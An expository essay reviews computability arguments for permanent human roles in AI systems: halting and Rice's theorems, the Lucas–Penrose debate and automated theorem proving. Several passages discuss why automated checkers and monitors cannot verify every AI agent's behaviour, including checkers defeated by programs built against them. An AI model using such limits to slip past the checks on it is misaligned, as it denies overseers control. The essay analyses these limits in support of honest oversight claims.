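# The track record of computability arguments for lasting human roles in AI systems

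## What the three theorems say and how they became forecasts

A computability argument about artificial intelligence (AI) uses a theorem about what no algorithm can do to draw a conclusion about what AI cannot do or what people must keep doing. Most such arguments rest on three results. In 1931, Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal proof. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. Henry Rice extended Turing's result in 1953 to almost every other question about what programs do. The theorems are proven, but the steps that lead from them to forecasts about machines and people are disputed.

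A recent example is *How Gödel and Turing outlined the limits of AI*, an article by the software developer Golo Roden that the German technology site heise online published in June 2026. It starts with a chatbot that invents a book title. Roden argues that developers cannot train away such hallucinations with more data or a better architecture, and traces them to the limits that ended David Hilbert's programme of 1928. Hilbert wanted a foundation for mathematics that was free of contradiction, could prove every true statement, and had a mechanical procedure for deciding what follows from the axioms.

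If reasoning of this kind works, no amount of research will produce a system whose output needs no checking, and the checking may be permanent work for somebody. If it doesn't, people who plan careers or write oversight rules around it are relying on a mathematical guarantee that doesn't exist. The argument also circulates well beyond specialists. In *AI like ChatGPT can program, but it struggles with a simple task*, the gaming site Mein-MMO answers readers' fear of losing their jobs with Gödel's theorem. In *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026), the Ukrainian news site InternetUA presents Turing's result as a refutation of the "technological singularity", the idea that self-improving machines will end up solving every problem.

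### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is a method set out in a finite number of exact instructions, which a person could follow with pencil and paper and without any insight. Turing made the idea precise with an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every computation for which an algorithm exists. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because its notion of an algorithm is informal. The evidence for it is still strong, because logicians in the 1930s proposed quite different definitions of "computable" that all turned out to cover the same functions.

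The Church-Turing thesis connects theorems about Turing machines to chatbots. Zhang (2026) notes in *What AI Cannot Solve* that an AI whose training, reasoning and tools are all algorithms remains subject to the limits on algorithms. Adding randomness does not remove those limits. Pérez-Acle (2026) shows in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that anyone with a coin-flipping classifier that was right with probability at least two thirds on every program could use it to build one that flips no coins. Whether the thesis has any bearing on brains is a separate question, because it covers what a person can do by following rules and leaves open whether people do anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns that recent writers, particularly on the philosophy of mind, often misunderstand the thesis.

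### The halting theorem

The halting problem is to determine, given a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still open in November 2026, is that no such number exists, so the program stops only if the conjecture is false. Anyone who could reliably predict whether the program stops could therefore settle the conjecture in an afternoon, as Computer Things' *Turing kicked us out of Heaven* (2023) puts it.

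Suppose that somebody offers a program `halts(p, x)` that always finishes and is always right: it returns True if program `p` stops on input `x`, and False if `p` runs forever. Programs are text, so a program can receive its own text as input. Five more lines are then enough to cause trouble:

```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
    return
```

Suppose `contrary` is run on its own text. If `halts(contrary, contrary)` returns True, `contrary` enters the endless loop. If it returns False, `contrary` skips the loop and stops. Both answers are wrong, and `halts` can return no other, so no program can do what `halts` was supposed to do. Computer scientists call the halting problem undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm gives the right answer on every input in finite time.

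The proof doesn't depend on how `halts` works or how fast it runs. It could be a page of arithmetic or a neural network with a trillion parameters. For any candidate, the proof also constructs a program on which that candidate fails. This program differs between candidates, so a second predictor may well be right about the program that defeats the first, but it will fail on a different program built against it.

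The halting problem is semi-decidable, which means that an algorithm can confirm every "yes" in finite time but may run forever on a "no". If a program stops, running it will eventually show this. But waiting can never confirm that a program will run forever, since it might stop at the next step.

### Rice's theorem

A semantic property is a property of what a program computes, not of how its code is written. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, gives the example "This agent stays within its refund limit." Suppose the agent is a program that takes a customer's request and returns the amount to refund, and the limit is $100. Could a checker read any such program and always tell correctly whether it stays within the limit?

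No checker could do this for every agent, because it would solve the halting problem. For any program `p` and input `x`, we can write an agent that responds to every request by running `p` on `x`, discarding the result, and then returning $1,000. If `p` halts on `x`, the agent breaks the limit, and if `p` runs forever, the agent never pays anyone and so keeps to the limit. A correct verdict on the agent is therefore a correct verdict on `p`, and the five-line program is already proof that no method can give one every time. The checker needs only the agent's text, so nobody has to run the agent.

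Rice's theorem generalises the trick to show that every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable over all programs. An appendix to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the proof. It starts with a program that never returns anything and a second program, `g`, chosen so that exactly one of the two has the property. It then constructs a third program that runs `p` on `x` and afterwards behaves exactly like `g`. Whether this third program has the property depends entirely on whether `p` stops.

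The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text. A checker can easily decide whether a program contains a payment instruction, and a program without one will never overpay. But a checker that rejects every program with a payment instruction also rejects many that would have behaved correctly.

Undecidable properties also differ in how hard they are to check. A person or program watching the agent can confirm every violation of the refund limit, but cannot always confirm compliance. Pérez-Acle shows that it is harder to check whether a program will eventually answer every customer, because no algorithm can confirm all the compliant programs or all the violators.

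### Incompleteness and the search for proofs

Gödel's theorems concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can list and check. Krötzsch (2026), in the Dresden lecture *Gödel, Turing und der ganze Rest*, describes a formal system as an implementable procedure for proving theorems in finitely many steps. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The first theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, is that any consistent formal system strong enough for a certain amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical statements. The second is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

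Gödel's proof constructs a statement that amounts to "this statement is not provable in the present system". The halting theorem gives a shorter route to a slightly weaker result. Suppose a formal system proves only true statements and, for every program and input, can prove either "this stops" or "this never stops". A program could then decide halting by listing the system's proofs until it found the right one. Since no program can decide halting, there must be some program and input for which the system proves neither statement. That program never stops on that input, because if it did, a step-by-step record of the run would serve as a proof. So "this never stops" is true, but the system cannot prove it.

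Machines can still prove theorems. In *Gödel's Proof*, Suber warns against confusing a test for whether something is a proof with a test for whether a statement has one. In any well-made system, a machine can routinely test a proof by checking that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Whether a statement has a proof is generally undecidable but semi-decidable, because a machine can generate every finite text in order of length, check whether each one proves the statement, and stop when one does. This search finds a proof if one exists and otherwise runs forever.

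Given enough time, a blind mechanical search could therefore find every theorem that a mathematician could prove within a given formal system. For interesting theorems the search would take absurdly long, but Gödel's theorems don't concern speed. They limit what anyone, human or machine, can prove from a given set of axioms. Stronger axioms may settle a statement that weaker ones left open, as Zhang points out, though the stronger system will leave other statements undecided.

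### What the theorems leave open

These results depend on the order of their quantifiers, which forecasts based on them often ignore. The halting theorem is that for every algorithm there is an input on which that algorithm gives a wrong answer or none. But there is no input on which every algorithm fails, because for any one program and input, either the algorithm that just prints "stops" or the one that just prints "never stops" is right. Finding out which is right can be very hard, but people have done it. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s established, without solving the halting problem, that a program searching for a counterexample to the theorem will never stop.

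An algorithm may also be right on most inputs. To see how often ordinary cases cause difficulty, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Each test ran a program for a fixed number of steps and cleared it if it had not yet performed a forbidden operation. About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. A test of 8 steps wrongly cleared 30% of the longest unsafe programs. Across all lengths, a test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs and a test of 128 steps missed none. These error counts leave out programs whose true status remained unknown. Random programs are not much like the software people write, so the percentages should not be applied to it. The experiment does illustrate the contrast between random programs and programs designed to defeat a checker. When Pérez-Acle wrote programs to defeat particular checkers, in the manner of `contrary`, all seven checkers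 that were quicker than a full run failed every time.

A checker is sound if it never asserts anything false, even if it often answers "don't know". According to introductory course notes from the University of Illinois, working programs already answer the halting question for most of the programs people give them, but have to answer "I can't tell" for some others. No checker for a semantic property can be sound, always finish and never answer "don't know".

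A common objection to these arguments is that they may not apply to real computers, which have finite memory and can be switched off. The theorem does not strictly apply to finite machines, but much of the practical difficulty remains. Computer Things describes a conference speaker who announced that a programming language had solved the halting problem because all its programs had a timeout. A time limit does make every such question decidable, since one can run the program until the limit. But it also changes the question, so the Goldbach program would check the conjecture only up to some number, and finding the answer can still take a long time. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is always right about the first T steps of every program must, on some program, take roughly T steps itself.

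Turing seems to have drawn this conclusion early. In a February 1947 lecture, according to Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

### From theorem to forecast

Forecasts based on these results need extra premises, which writers often add without saying so. Andreas Keller's essay on the halting problem, in Against Professional Philosophy's *Creativistic Philosophy* (2026), is an example. Keller argues that any algorithm for writing programs to a specification (an exact statement of what a program is supposed to achieve) must either fail to produce a result for some specifications or sometimes produce a wrong one. This follows from the mathematics. Keller then adds that, "unlike creative humans", no such system could correct all its mistakes or close all its gaps on its own. The comparison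 with humans is a new premise that doesn't follow from any theorem about algorithms.

Four questions help to bring such premises into the open.

1. Does the task need the general problem solved? A gatekeeper who must pass a correct verdict on every program that anyone might submit faces an undecidable problem. A programmer who has to deliver one working program does not, and can choose to write one that is easy to check.

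2. Are humans exempt from the limit? If they are not, the theorem restricts people and machines alike and gives people no advantage. Some authors assert the exemption outright. A headnote in Mind Matters' *Programmer* (2024), introducing an excerpt by the programmer Winston Ewert, has it that no computer knows when another will halt, "though humans do", and an opinion piece in Physik Journal (2025) holds that software must obey the laws of mathematics while biological intelligence need not. Philosophers have argued over the exemption for decades, and William Rapaport's draft *Will AI Succeed?* observes that no proof that some part of cognition is non-computable has won general acceptance.

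3. Could another machine supply what is missing? Showing that one system needs help from outside is different from showing that the help must come from a person. A second program can answer correctly where the first fails, and a machine can add an axiom as easily as a mathematician can, although choosing a good one is harder.

4. What was forecast, and what happened? A forecast that names a task can fail. A forecast that AI will never be all-knowing cannot, and it offers little guidance to anyone deciding what to study or whom to hire. When a forecast does fail, the theorem behind it is untouched; the fault lies in one of the added premises.

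Forecasters have drawn two different conclusions from the theorems. One is a capability cap, the claim that AI can never match humans at some task. The other is that there must always be a human in the loop, a person whose judgment or approval a system needs before or while it acts. Writers often treat the two as the same claim, but neither implies the other.

Even if a cap exists, and people really are better than any machine at judging whether unfamiliar programs are safe, it doesn't follow that anyone has to employ them to do it. Pérez-Acle lists several automatic gatekeepers already in use, among them the eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's core. It admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones, without referring doubtful cases to a person. The operators accept the loss of some useful programs.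 A limit on what machines can judge creates work for human judges only where someone considers the loss from rejection too great and human judgment worth paying for despite its errors.

Now suppose there is no cap and AI does every task at least as well as any person. A human may still be needed. A lawyer who drafts a will far better than the client could still needs the client's signature, because the will is supposed to express what the client wants. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues for a human role of roughly this kind, starting from Gödel's theorems and Turing's "oracle machine", an ordinary machine that can put questions it cannot decide to an outside source. It claims that a monitor which applies rules to a system's record cannot always tell from that record whether the system has drifted from its goal, and that human judgment must fill the gap. This could be true even if machines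 outperformed people at everything. For the same reason, it guarantees people less than it may appear to, because the person whose approval a system needs may have very little to do and may be no good at the task.

A more cautious use of the theorems draws neither conclusion. In *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, Dougherty (2026) asks students to apply Rice's theorem to automated content moderation, code review and the verification of AI behaviour, and to notice when a vendor promises a guarantee that covers every case. Dougherty writes that such guarantees "can never be total". This is a claim about what vendors can honestly promise, and it holds even if the human reviewer their product replaces also missed things.

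## Lucas and Penrose on minds and machines

The strongest limit on machines that anyone has drawn from these theorems is that no machine can equal a human mathematician. Supporters of this claim accept that machines may calculate faster and even prove more theorems. They argue that for every machine there is a true statement of arithmetic that it cannot prove but that people can see is true. Most of the debate has been about whether humans are exempt from the limit.

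### From Nagel and Newman to Lucas

Ernest Nagel and James R. Newman gave an early version of this argument in their 1958 book *Gödel's Proof*. They reasoned that a calculating machine follows fixed instructions, much as a formal system has fixed axioms and rules, so by Gödel's theorem it cannot answer some questions of arithmetic. Mathematicians, they argued, can devise new rules.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam replied in 1960. He considered a machine T that proves exactly the statements one particular mathematician can prove. T's Gödel sentence, G, amounts to "T cannot prove this". The mathematician can show that if T is consistent, then G is true, but T can prove this conditional statement too. To prove G itself, the mathematician would have to prove that T is consistent, and there is little reason to think anyone could do this for a very complicated T. According to the Internet Encyclopedia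 of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the logician Hartley Rogers had raised the issue of consistency in 1957. Much of the later debate consists of attempts to get around the consistency condition.

The best-known attempt is *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, by the Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961). Lucas argues that a machine has a finite number of parts, and so a finite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, which one could write down as the rules and axioms of a formal system. Anything the machine can produce as true is then a theorem of that system, but the system cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. He holds that we can see this sentence is true, and concludes that the machine is not a complete model of the mind.

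Adding the missing sentence to the machine doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. A device that keeps adding Gödel sentences automatically doesn't help either, because it must follow some finite rule, and Gödel's construction works on the machine with that rule included.

Lucas compares the argument to a game. The mechanist, who believes that minds are machines, first names a particular machine. Lucas then finds something that a mind can do and that machine cannot. Turing had already pointed out in 1950 that each such victory is over a single machine, with "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines". Lucas answers that one at a time is enough, since the mechanist has to say that the mind is some particular machine. In *Satan stultified*, a reply to critics, Lucas (1968) calls the argument "a schema of disproof", which works only once the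 mechanist has made a specific claim. He also concedes that it needs philosophical as well as mathematical premises.

Lucas can win the game only if he knows which machines are consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence, which makes that sentence false. A player who asserts every machine's Gödel sentence will therefore assert some falsehoods. A more careful player would assert it only for consistent machines, but no algorithm can pick those out, and assuming that Lucas can do so without one assumes what the game was supposed to prove. In *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020), an issue of Studia Semiotyczne devoted to these arguments, the philosopher Stanisław Krajewski presents a general theorem that anyone who applies Lucas's method systematically becomes inconsistent.

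People also have similar blind spots. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas cannot assert it without contradiction, though everyone else can see that it is true. Seeing a truth that another reasoner cannot see therefore does not show that one has no such limits oneself.

### Penrose's version

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), this time starting from Turing's theorem. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) looked back on the earlier paper and admitted that Turing's theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies more directly to machines.

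The argument starts with a numbered list of all the programs that take one whole number as input. C_q(n) denotes the run of program number q on input n. A procedure called A takes two numbers, q and n, and tries to establish that C_q(n) never stops. A signals success by stopping. It may fail to settle some cases, but it must be sound, meaning that it stops only if C_q(n) runs forever. A stands for all the methods mathematicians can use to show that a computation never stops.

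1. Give A the same number twice. The run A(n, n) depends only on n, so it is itself one of the numbered programs, say number k. For every n, A(n, n) and C_k(n) are the same computation.
2. Let n be k. Then A(k, k) and C_k(k) are the same computation.
3. If this computation stopped, A would be signalling that C_k(k) never stops. That would be false, and A is sound. So the computation never stops.
4. C_k(k) therefore runs forever, and so does A(k, k), which means that A never establishes the fact.

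Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow these steps and learn something about C_k(k) that A cannot establish. Penrose concludes that human mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true.

The logician Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, found nothing wrong with the theorem, which is close to a general form of Gödel's result that Stephen Kleene proved in 1943. But he found several technical errors in the surrounding discussion, including a confusion between consistency and a stronger condition called omega-consistency. Penrose (1996) accepted the corrections in a response to nine commentators, and he and Feferman agreed that the errors alone did not refute the argument.

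The argument's weak point is the word "knowably". The philosopher Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts Penrose's conclusion as stated but sees no threat to AI in it, because our mathematical reasoning might follow an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that we cannot know is sound. Penrose grants that these are "logical possibilities" but asks whether they are plausible. With that concession, the basic argument no longer proves that mathematicians are not machines and has to rely on judgments about which kinds of machine are likely.

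### Whether people know that their methods are sound

Mathematicians are confident that many particular systems are sound. Few doubt that the standard axioms of arithmetic are true, and anyone who accepts them can reasonably accept their Gödel sentence. But a machine with slightly stronger axioms can prove that sentence too. Penrose's argument works only if people can recognise the soundness of whatever system captures *all* of their own mathematical reasoning.

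Penrose argues that mathematicians could see that a formal system capturing their own reasoning is sound, because it would consist of axioms and rules, and they would hardly rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers replies that a computational copy of a brain need not be built from explicit axioms and rules, and might be a large network that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. One can always convert such a network into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the network, and nobody could see by inspection that they are valid.

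People can't keep adding new principles by recipe either. Turing showed in 1939 that if you start with ordinary arithmetic and repeatedly add the statement that the system so far is consistent, continuing past every finite stage, you can eventually prove every true statement of the form "this program never stops". But Feferman endorses Penrose's comment that no algorithm can specify the whole series of additions in advance, so a machine cannot complete the series by following a rule. People would have an advantage only if they could recognise the right additions without any rule and without limit, and nobody has shown that they can.

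Feferman's opinion carries some weight because he was sympathetic to Penrose's conclusion. He thought it extremely implausible that a computational model could account for the mind, but wrote that Penrose's argument "does nothing for me personally to bolster that point of view".

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which most of the early commentators overlooked. Suppose that a system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I trust my reasoning, so I conclude that F is sound. The system F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", must then be sound too, and so its Gödel sentence is true. I reached this conclusion by assuming that I am F, so F′ should be able to reach it too. But F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concludes that I am not F, whatever F may be. This version has the advantage that nobody has to check that F is sound.

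Chalmers, drawing on a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, locates the fault in the premise that I know my own reasoning is sound. Take a reasoner who is certain that it never believes a contradiction, and a sentence S that amounts to "I do not believe S". If the reasoner believed S, it would also believe that it believed S, which is a contradiction. Since it is certain that this never happens, it concludes that it does not believe S. But that conclusion is equivalent to S, so the reasoner now believes S and has contradicted itself. The derivation doesn't mention computation, so it applies to humans as much as to machines. The contradiction therefore seems to come from the reasoner's certainty about itself, not from the assumption that it is a machine.

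Penrose answers that the paradox disappears if the reasoner may assert only statements of the form "this program never stops". To show that such a reasoner can trust itself, he imagines one that asserts all the true statements of this form and no others. The example is coherent, but this reasoner is not computable, and the difficulty returns for a computable one. Claiming that a computable reasoner makes no mistakes about such statements amounts to claiming that a program that searches for a mistake never stops. So the question is still whether people know for certain that they are sound or only have a well-founded confidence in it, which a machine could also have.

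Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made a broader criticism of this kind in *Why Gödel's theorem cannot refute computationalism* (1998), arguing that Penrose's reasoning shifts between precise and imprecise senses of its key terms and that similar arguments will fail in the same way. Krajewski reaches a related conclusion, that we cannot prove that we are consistent.

### Human error

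Gödel's theorem limits machines that never contradict themselves, and people do contradict themselves. Turing remarked in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, which suggests a reply to Lucas and Penrose. If we allow a machine to guess and sometimes be wrong, as we allow mathematicians, the theorem no longer shows that there are truths the machine can never state.

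Lucas rejects the idea that people might simply be inconsistent machines. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent machine would assert anything. People are selective about what they assert, and when they notice a contradiction they try to get rid of it. Lucas calls their inconsistencies "mistakes rather than set policies". He adds that a machine that made mistakes and corrected them would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

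This last claim is doubtful. Consider a machine that starts by labeling every program as one that never stops. It runs all the programs in parallel and changes the label of any that stops. The machine makes infinitely many mistakes, but it eventually corrects each one, so its final label for every program is right, including the one for C_k(k). Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to these final labels because no algorithm can list them, which also means the machine has no general way to identify which labels are final. The machine isn't a mathematician, but it shows that self-correction affects what the theorem rules out.

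Penrose considers human errors irrelevant to his argument. He says that individual mathematicians make mistakes, but that these are correctable, and that mathematicians measure their work against an ideal standard of proof. Drew McDermott, one of the commentators, raised the case of Alfred Kempe, who published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. Percy Heawood found the error only in 1890. Penrose replies that the mistake was correctable and that Kempe's ideas contributed to the successful proof of 1976.

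Penrose also thinks it would take a "conspiracy" for errors to save the machine view. His argument involves only a finite set of assertions, and he finds it incredible that no computational procedure could remove the false ones. Some procedure certainly could, even if it just used a list of the errors, but it is hard to know which procedure has the right list.

Chalmers is willing to grant that people's underlying reasoning is sound, and he does not rely on human error to answer Penrose. If error were the only flaw in Penrose's argument, no sound machine could duplicate certain parts of our arithmetical ability, and we would somehow have to be unsound to see that Gödel sentences are true. Chalmers finds that hard to believe.

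### A machine that nobody could identify

If people are sound but can't prove it, they could be machines without knowing which. Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, reconstructs Lucas's argument in its strongest form. Let W be a particular machine, described by its program. Benacerraf derives a contradiction from three assumptions: that I can prove that W contains basic arithmetic, that I can prove that everything W proves is something I can prove, and that W can prove everything I can. Lucas rejects the third and concludes that no machine matches us, but rejecting either of the others also removes the contradiction. The result is then that "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one".

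Whether someone can construct a machine's Gödel sentence also depends on how the machine is presented. Someone with the full program can do it, but someone with only a sealed box that prints theorems may have no idea how to begin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas later replied that other mathematicians and computers could help work out the sentence for any given system. They could, but this is the easier part of the task, and the helpers would still have to establish that the system is consistent.

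Even if a brain scan revealed the algorithm we run, it would not solve this problem, because, as Chalmers points out, the scan would bring in evidence from outside the system. A machine can learn which machine it is from laboratory evidence, rather than by pure reasoning, without contradiction.

Penrose finds the idea of an unidentifiable algorithm far-fetched. He argues that, to match human understanding, it would have to settle questions that the usual axioms of set theory can't, and that this ability could not have helped our ancestors survive. He concludes that natural selection must have favoured a general ability to understand. This is a fair point against a special-purpose mathematical algorithm, but a general ability might be computational too, and if Penrose assumes it isn't, he assumes his conclusion.

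Penrose also has an argument about machines that people build. He argues that a robot's finished program may be unfathomable, but its makers know the procedures that produced it, such as the training of artificial neural networks, and one could in principle use these to construct a formal system covering everything the robot would firmly assert. The first half of this describes current AI rather well, since developers know how they train a network much better than they know how the trained network works. But a training procedure doesn't come with a proof that the network will assert only truths. For his argument to work, the robot would have to know that its own firmest beliefs are sound, a premise Chalmers had already challenged.

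### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers.

Suppose that some sound machine can prove exactly what people could ever prove about numbers. Its Gödel sentence is true, but by Gödel's theorem the machine cannot prove it, so no human could prove it by any method either. Thanks to later work on diophantine equations, the sentence can be rewritten as the claim that a particular equation has no solutions. So if the mind is equivalent to a machine, there are equations that have no solutions but that nobody will ever be able to prove have none.

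Lucas and Penrose need the first alternative, but the second is not absurd, since there is no obvious reason why humans should be able to settle every question about every equation. Penrose concedes that, put this way, the existence of a machine equivalent to human mathematicians "does not seem at all out of the question". He recalls that as a student in the early 1950s he was disturbed by the thought of truths beyond human reason, and was delighted to learn that Gödel's theorem does not assert that such truths exist, though it doesn't rule them out either.

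Gödel's own view is less clear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Lucas's view that Gödel rejected the second alternative, while Roman Kossak writes in his preface to the Studia Semiotyczne issue that Gödel believed both. On either account, Gödel had no proof of the first alternative, which Lucas and Penrose wanted to establish.

Recent work has tried to make the disjunction precise, since "provable by a human mind in principle" has no exact definition, unlike "provable in this formal system." In articles from 2016 to 2018, the philosopher Peter Koellner set out formal rules for truth and knowability under which one can prove the disjunction as a whole. Kossak reports that logicians have, after thorough analysis, rejected the arguments of Lucas and Penrose for the first half. Some contributors to the issue ask instead what the contest between minds and machines is supposed to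 mean. Feferman quotes a similar doubt from George Boolos's earlier introduction to Gödel's lecture, where Boolos wrote that saying a Turing machine may represent a mind leaves entirely open how it does so.

### What the argument would lead one to observe

Lucas's version of the claim that machines can't equal mathematicians has almost no observable consequences. He allows that people may build machines to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and that these machines may outdo human minds in nearly every respect. He denies only that one machine could simulate *every* piece. A machine that proves a famous conjecture is therefore not a counterexample, because the conjecture was not that machine's own Gödel sentence.

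Lucas also considers a very complex machine that answers its Gödel question correctly. He writes that it would not be "a machine within the meaning of the act", and that its builders would have created a mind. This means that no machine's performance could refute his thesis, but it also makes the thesis much less relevant to what work will be left for people, since an electronic mind that could do everything a mathematician does would be consistent with it. The exception is also hard to apply to present AI systems, because they run as programs on ordinary computers and a Turing machine could in principle reproduce their every step.

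Penrose was more willing to say what he expected. *Shadows of the Mind* includes an imaginary conversation between a human and an advanced robot mathematician, which *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (Moravec, 1995) describes as a summary of the surrounding 200 pages. Penrose wrote that he certainly did not believe a computer-controlled robot could keep up such "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue". He also expected that sensitive enough questioning would, at least in most cases, eventually expose a machine without understanding. Chatbots now converse fluently about mathematics, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Penrose was wrong about dialogue, but his claim about questioning is harder to judge because he gave no deadline.

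Human performance can't settle the matter any more than machine performance can. Tim Maudlin objected that everything a person says in a lifetime is finite, so some program could produce the same output. Penrose answered that this would rule out inferring any physical theory from observations, which are always finite too. A program that stored a reply to every possible question would also need an absurd amount of memory, and somebody who understood mathematics would have to fill it in. These are good objections to a giant table of stored answers, but they don't show that a program of reasonable size that worked out its answers would fail.

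Penrose ultimately rests the claim on physics. He argues that we infer that the laws of nature are deterministic from a theory that has passed other tests, rather than observing it directly, and that we could learn in the same way that some physical processes are beyond computation. He expects a future theory linking quantum and classical physics to involve such processes, and suggests that the brain uses them in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. That theory did not exist when he wrote, which he admitted put him at a disadvantage. Another commentator, Stanley Klein, doubted that delicate quantum effects could influence neurons, because brain tissue is warm and flexible.

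### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complexity

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue for a similar limit on different grounds in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). Rapaport (2023) summarises their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. They claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. They also claim that the brain is a complex system and that nobody can model complex systems in this way. They conclude that human-level AI and anything beyond it are impossible.

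Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean roughly one whose behaviour depends on a long history and does not average out over time and space. They argue that no amount of data will yield a model that reliably predicts such a system. To support this, they survey the existing kinds of model and find that none of them fits. This falls short of a computability theorem, which would also cover methods that nobody has thought of yet. Rapaport objects that they would have to show that no other kind of model is logically possible, and that they don't. He also notes that a textbook they cite on complex systems calls such systems "algorithmic".

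The demand for emulation is just as questionable, because an AI system doesn't have to copy a brain to do what a brain does. Rapaport also sees no reason why it should have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that mathematical proof provides, which human drivers don't have. Rapaport suggests comparing total serious accidents instead. People also manage in a complex world without an exact model of it, so the lack of one can't by itself explain why machines would fall short.

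Unlike Lucas, Landgrebe and Smith hold a view that can be tested against evidence. They describe mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, and argue that machines cannot master language because no training data could adequately represent how people use it. Systems trained on large collections of text now hold long conversations about almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith could still deny that this is mastery, but they would have to say what a machine that had mastered language would do differently.

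## Mathematicians and automated theorem proving

The argument about whether mathematicians will have anything left to do is older than Lucas and Penrose's arguments about what mathematicians can see that machines cannot. It began before anyone had proved that undecidable problems exist. In a 1927 paper on Hilbert's theory of proof, John von Neumann wrote that if somebody found a general method for telling whether a formula is provable, mathematics as then practised would cease to exist, because anyone could settle any question by following a mechanical recipe. He believed that there was no such method, though he could not yet show it. The Cambridge number theorist G. H. Hardy took the same view in a 1928 lecture. If there were mechanical rules for solving every mathematical problem, he said, "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". He thought it very fortunate that no such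 rules existed.

Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical set of rules can solve every mathematical problem, as von Neumann and Hardy had believed. In 1944 the logician Emil Post constructed a set of numbers, K, whose members an algorithm can list, though no algorithm can decide whether any given number is in K. Any formal system that proves only true statements of the form "n is not in K" fails to prove some true statement of that form. Post called such sets "creative" and drew the bolder conclusion that mathematical thinking "is, and must remain, essentially creative".

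However, Post's method for finding the missing statement is an algorithm. Given a description of the formal system, a program can compute the right number n and add "n is not in K" as a new axiom. This is safe only if the system was already sound, and neither programs nor people have a general way of knowing whether it was.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a modern version of the argument in a 2002 lecture, *Gödel and the End of Physics*, saying that Gödel's theorem ensured "there would always be a job for mathematicians".

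Von Neumann had called undecidability only a necessary condition for mathematics as he knew it, while Hawking treated incompleteness as a sufficient one. Even if a decision procedure would put mathematicians out of work, the lack of one doesn't guarantee their jobs. A machine that solved nine in ten of the problems mathematicians work on, and ran forever on the rest, would not be a decision procedure, but it could leave them with much less to do.

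The claim that a decision procedure would end mathematics is also doubtful. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement of elementary geometry, and geometers kept working. One reason is that decision procedures can be too slow to use. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is also decidable, yet Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that the time any procedure needs for the hardest statements grows doubly exponentially with their length.

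### The cost of searching for a proof

The theorems never ruled out that a machine could prove every provable statement, because a blind search through all possible texts eventually finds any proof that exists. But such a search is impractical because there are too many texts to check. Suppose proofs use 100 different symbols and the shortest proof of some theorem is 1,000 symbols long, about half a page. There are 100^1000, or 10^2000, texts of that length. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had checked a billion billion texts per second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked about 10^116 texts.

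Gödel saw that the time needed to find a proof is a separate matter from undecidability. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, he asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of length at most n. This question is decidable because there are only finitely many texts of that length to try. If the time needed grew only in proportion to n or n², Gödel wrote, a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions "could be completely replaced by a machine", in spite of undecidability. His question is close to what is now called P versus NP, which is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. P versus NP is still open, although in October 2026 AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

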